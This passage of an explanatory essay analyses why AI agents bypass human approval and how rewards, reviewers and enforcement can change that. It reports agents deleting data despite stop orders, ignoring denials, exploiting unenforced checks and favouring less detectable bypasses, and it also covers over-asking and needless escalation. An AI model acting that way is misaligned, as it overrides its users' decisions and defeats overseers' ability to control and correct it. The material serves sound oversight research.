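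The size of the inbox is consistent with the agent having lost the instruction. When Yue later asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent said that it did and that it had broken the rule. That answer is only weak evidence against a lost instruction, because Yue's question included the rule. But a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, unless those messages reached the model late or not at all. A copy of the model's input just before the first deletion would show whether the rule was still there.

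The developer may also have told the agent not to ask. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco investigated why Claude Code kept starting work that Milco had not approved, and found a paragraph about this in its system prompt. According to that paragraph, the user was not watching and could not answer questions, and the model should carry out reversible actions without asking if they followed from the original request. The model was to stop only for destructive actions or real changes in the task's scope.

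Milco was in fact watching and had set Claude Code to manual approval. The paragraph was also in the program installed on Milco's work computer, though the agent there said it was not in its prompt. Milco concluded that Claude Code adds the paragraph only in some sessions. This is a user's finding, and Anthropic may have had reasons for the paragraph that Milco could not see.

An agent that follows such a paragraph will ask fewer questions even if training never discouraged it from asking. The harness enforces permission prompts regardless of what the model has been told, so the paragraph can't be why a command gets past one. Milco added an instruction that canceled the paragraph but did not report how the agent's behavior changed. Running the same tasks with and without the paragraph would measure its effect.

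In other cases, the permission check is faulty. Yan describes a Gemini CLI user who wrote rules to stop the agent from deleting branches of a code repository and running other dangerous commands. The program listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the problem and found that the program loaded the rules but didn't enforce them for shell commands.

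The harness had never denied the command, so the agent had no denial to accept or bypass. Someone who saw only the list of rules and the deleted branch would think the agent had overridden one.

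## Changing the reward, the approval process or enforcement

If the harness fails to enforce a rule, developers can fix that without retraining the model. A habit learned from reward is harder to remove, because training keeps reinforcing it as long as bypassing earns more than asking. Developers can change every term in the earlier comparison of these two choices. With the slow reviewer, who approves 30% of requests and takes ten steps to answer, asking was worth 0.225, and bypassing was worth 0.9 with an expected penalty E of 0.1. The table shows how several changes would raise the value of asking, and how large E would then have to be to make the two choices equal in value.

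| Change to the slow channel | Value of asking | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| No charge for the request (c = 0) | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| No charge for waiting | 0.280 | 0.720 |
| Reward of 0.8 for stopping and reporting | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| Reviewer approves 95% | 0.756 | 0.244 |
| Reward of 0.8 for stopping, no charge for waiting | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| Reviewer approves 95%, no charge for waiting | 0.930 | 0.070 |

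The reward for stopping has a large effect here because the reviewer refuses 70% of requests. But even with that reward and no penalty for waiting, asking has a value of 0.84, below the 0.9 for bypassing. If developers also raise the expected penalty for bypassing to 0.2, the value of bypassing falls to 0.8 and asking becomes the better choice.

A penalty of 0.2 is still only just enough, because the agent can also ask for approval and then ignore a denial. After a denial, stopping earns 0.8 and going ahead earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With the original penalty of 0.1, asking and ignoring denials would be worth 0.91, more than either of the other choices. A penalty of 0.25 would make stopping after a denial strictly better than going ahead.

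Raising the reward for stopping after a denial reduces what the agent gains by ignoring the denial. Approving requests faster or more often doesn't change that gain, so even when a reviewer approves 95% of requests, the agent has the same incentive to ignore each denial.

### Rewards that lead to over-asking

A reward for accepting denials can also encourage an agent to seek them. Suppose an agent finishes a difficult task half the time, so trying has an expected reward of 0.5. If it instead requests something the manager is sure to refuse, and then stops, it receives 0.8 minus the 0.02 penalty for the request. Training would favor the pointless request. To prevent this, the grader could give the 0.8 only when the task required the refused action and the rules reserved that action for approval.

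Over-asking means requesting approval when none is needed. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist people, sets out a reward that depends on whether a question was needed. The agent earns 1 for correctly not asking and 1 minus a small charge for a needed question. It loses 1 for failing to ask when it should have, and only the small charge for an unnecessary question. If a question has probability u of being needed and the charge is c, asking is worth u − c and not asking is worth 1 − 2u. The agent should therefore ask when

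u > (1 + c) / 3

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would ask whenever the question is at least about 37% likely to be needed. The reward doesn't depend on the reviewer's answer, so frequent refusals would not teach the agent to stop asking. But this reward covers only the decision to ask, and developers would need another term for what the agent does after a denial.

Trinh and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for a useful question and −0.1 for an irrelevant one. Leaving aside the final reward, this makes a question worthwhile if it is more than 25% likely to be useful. They measure the agent's questioning with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of missing details the agent found. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing details scores only 14.5%, because 92% of its questions were irrelevant.

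Their tests of finished models found both missed details and irrelevant questions. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered only 14% of the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro uncovered 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Simply rewarding models for asking more questions might help GPT-5.3-Codex but make Gemini more tiresome to work with.

### Teaching a model when to escalate

*Act or Escalate?* measured how eight language models weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of involving a person. A model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a human. In most runs it also received an estimate of how accurate such a prediction would be.

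If a wrong decision is four times as bad as escalating, a model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. At 70%, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for escalating.

With no costs stated, the models differed widely in the accuracy at which they escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was very likely right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A developer who replaces one model with another could therefore get far more or far fewer approval requests under the same rules.

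The study then tested two of the models with more room to reason, with a statement that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of escalating, or with both. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

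Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, worked better. The examples showed how to take the accuracy estimate from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including film recommendations, which the fine-tuning data did not include. When the prompt gave no accuracy estimate, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as escalating.

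This method suits optional questions better than required approvals, because an agent that is 99% sure a payment is correct still needs the manager's permission. Training it to escalate only when unsure could teach it to skip that request. The human in the study also never refused anything, so the results don't show whether the trained habit would last if requests were often denied.

### Fewer needless refusals

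Developers can also raise p by improving the reviewer, but the approval rate alone is a poor measure of review quality. A reviewer who immediately approves every request makes asking worth 0.98 in the example but prevents no harm.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, an automated reviewer that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves the command. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state, tells the agent why the command was refused and instructs it not to retry the same operation in another form.

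To test Caper, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table compares Caper with two other systems and with the same reviewing model without the record of effects.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
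| No approval step | 71.6% | n/a |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard blocked no commands, harmless or harmful. Without the effects, Caper's model prevented much more harm but also refused most harmless commands. If every request were harmless and waiting had no penalty, asking that stricter reviewer would be worth about 0.36, compared with 0.97 for asking Caper. If bypassing were worth 0.9, an agent would do better to ask Caper than to bypass, but not to ask the stricter reviewer. Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, so it would also shorten most waits for a human.

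The agents in this test had finished training, so Wu and colleagues did not test the calculation, which is a prediction about learning. Caper can't reverse effects outside the isolated workspace. It blocks outside connections during the trial run, which works for file changes but would not reveal the full result of a bank transfer.

Another approach offers the agent a permitted way to continue, so that a denial sets it back less. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls where an agent may send private or untrusted data. When the system refuses a call, it searches for allowed steps that would make the call acceptable. The agent might complete a missing prerequisite, remove confidential details with an approved tool, or obtain permission for that one call.

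This raises S in the value comparison without a special reward for stopping. If the agent could finish 60% of refused tasks in a permitted way, S would be 0.6 and asking through the slow channel would be worth 0.568. The agent would have little reason to seek denials, since it would still have to finish the task to get the reward.

Suggesting other steps after a denial can be dangerous. Lian and colleagues found that a single sentence naming another tool led most models to bypass the refusal. *APPA* checks the suggested steps against the same policy before they run. In 1,320 test episodes with these checks, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and agents still completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks. The tests mainly covered attempts to manipulate the agent or extract data, not agents that had learned from reward to bypass approval.

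### Approvals that let other work continue

An agent loses less by waiting for approval if it can do other work in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) calls this non-blocking approval. If the agent spends eight of the ten waiting steps on work the task needed anyway, the request adds only two steps. With a reward of 0.8 for stopping, this raises the value of asking from 0.683 to 0.806.

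Non-blocking approval is so far mostly a design proposal. Pan and Hou tested their whole interface on 50 business tasks, where the success rate was 88%, compared with 64% for a conventional interface. The improvement came from many changes at once, including better searches and error messages, and they did not test non-blocking approval separately.

Products use similar words for different behavior. *Sema Code* (2026), a design for coding agents, calls its approvals asynchronous because the user interface can deliver requests through a chat message or a web page, but the agent stays suspended until the user answers. The user can refuse, which aborts the operation, or send a correction so that the agent reconsiders. Suspending the agent prevents it from acting early, as Gemini did with the $51,800 transfer, but also delays the rest of its work.

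Letting agents continue working can also increase the number of requests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that are each missing a piece of information and rely on the same busy person. Each agent can search old records, ask the person or continue with other parts of its task. Suppose the records contain the answer half the time, and the person is available in half of all periods.

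With the values used in the example, an agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers half the time. An agent with one more unit of work should ask immediately and do that work if the person is free. If the person is busy, the agent should search instead and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person then answers 75% of the time. That agent does better overall, but each extra answer keeps other agents waiting.

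When two agents can do nothing until the same reviewer answers, the second waits two extra periods on average in this example. Agents that each minimize their own penalties tend to ask too often because they ignore this queue. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for the queue had an average penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for deciding when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the reviewer always answers correctly and never refuses. Their result still suggests that reducing the penalty for waiting has a limit, because if it produces enough extra requests, the reviewer becomes slower and more requests may time out.

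### Penalties and what they miss

A penalty on the whole attempt treats every action in it alike. Li and Shi instead penalized the specific action that broke a rule and gave a small credit for the action that complied with it. They kept the reward for finishing the task because penalties alone had taught agents to do nothing. They also started training with a few scripted examples of good conduct so that there would be compliant actions to reinforce.

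With all of these parts, nearly every episode was free of violations and task success stayed high. Without the credit and the examples, results were unreliable. On a benchmark of real shell commands, a penalty for destructive actions cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The small model solved only about a tenth of those tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence about more capable agents.

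Software can compare two requests to check whether an agent has broken the rule against repeating a refused one. If the agent was refused permission to move a file and copies it instead, software has more difficulty recognizing that the effect is the same. Li and Shi advise against using a trained model to judge compliance, since the agent may learn to get the model's approval without following the rule.

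Shen prevented profitable violations with a penalty and a check that caught every violation. In ordinary training, some bypasses will go unnoticed. A penalty of 0.4 with a 50% chance of detection, for example, is an expected penalty of 0.2. If another form of bypass carries the same penalty but has only a 5% chance of detection, its expected penalty is 0.02, so a bypass that earns a reward of 1 is still worth 0.98. Training would discourage the more visible form and favor the less visible one, so detected bypasses could fall while undetected ones rise.

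Raising the penalty doesn't remove this difference. To give the less visible bypass an expected penalty of 0.2, developers would have to deduct 4 points each time they caught it. With a penalty that large, a few false alarms could make the agent avoid legitimate actions. Developers can avoid this problem by improving detection or by making the bypass fail.

### Enforcement during training

If a check covers every route, the agent can't finish the task by bypassing approval. Bypassing is then worth −0.1 in the example, and asking for approval is better even with the slow reviewer and no reward for stopping.

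The earlier group of eight attempts shows the effect on learning. Four attempts ask, and the manager approves one. The other four try to pay without asking, but now the harness refuses the payment each time. The returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0 for asking and 0 for every attempted bypass, with a mean of 0.125. The attempts that ask have an average advantage of

(0.875 − 3 × 0.125) / 4 = +0.125

and each attempted bypass has an advantage of −0.125. Without enforcement, the averages were −0.375 for asking and +0.375 for bypassing. The check reverses the direction of the update with no added penalty, because a bypass no longer earns the task reward.

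Training against an incomplete check can teach the agent to find the gap. Suppose one of the four bypass attempts uses a route that the harness doesn't cover. It earns a reward of 1, which raises the mean to 0.25 and gives that attempt an advantage of +0.75, the same as the approved request. Over further updates, the agent earns a reward every time it takes the open route, but only 30% of the time when it requests approval.

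*Guarded Commits* (2026) gives an example of such a gap. A coding agent proposes a change to a shared project, and a person must approve it before the software merges it. If the agent also holds the merge credential, it can skip approval by calling the merge service directly. The credential has to stay with the component that checks for approval. Denial memory refuses calls with an effect that the harness has already denied, so it leaves this gap open if no denial has yet occurred.

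*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. A rule that lets an agent read a calendar for June but not July applies whether the agent calls the calendar's API or opens its web page. A setting determines how the agent should respond when it lacks permission.

| Setting | Response to a denied request |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission |
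| Skip | The agent suggests a way around the restricted resource, or asks how to proceed |
| Infer | A language model drafts the permission, and the user decides whether to grant it |
| YOLO | A language model grants the permission, and the agent tries again |

Ask and Skip leave the user in control. Infer drafts the permission for the user, which might shorten the wait, but a hurried user could approve a draft that is too broad. YOLO provides no protection beyond a log. An agent trained with YOLO would find that repeating a refused action eventually works. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated their system with a game, a calendar and a flight booking, but did not compare how agents behave in the four settings.

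The protection depends on an accurate list of what each call or page element can reach. If the list records that a call reads only January's appointments, but it also reads some of February's, the agent can see appointments the user didn't mean to share. If the list is too strict, the harness refuses harmless actions and p falls. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to edit one event could later use the same permission to delete another event that day.

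Enforcement added only after training restricts an agent's actions but does not change its habits. An agent that has learned to bypass approval will keep trying, and may succeed wherever the check has a gap. Changing the reward or the reviewer during training changes the habit itself, and the agent keeps the changed habit in settings with weaker checks. Algorithms that ignore human overrides, such as Q-learning, do not prevent the bypassing habit, because they still learn from denials.

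Enforcement during training does both, but the agent learns from it only that bypassing fails. If developers later train the same agent in an environment where the bypass works, the task reward will favor bypassing again. Developers could check for this before release by opening one bypass route in a test environment and counting how often the agent takes it after a denial.
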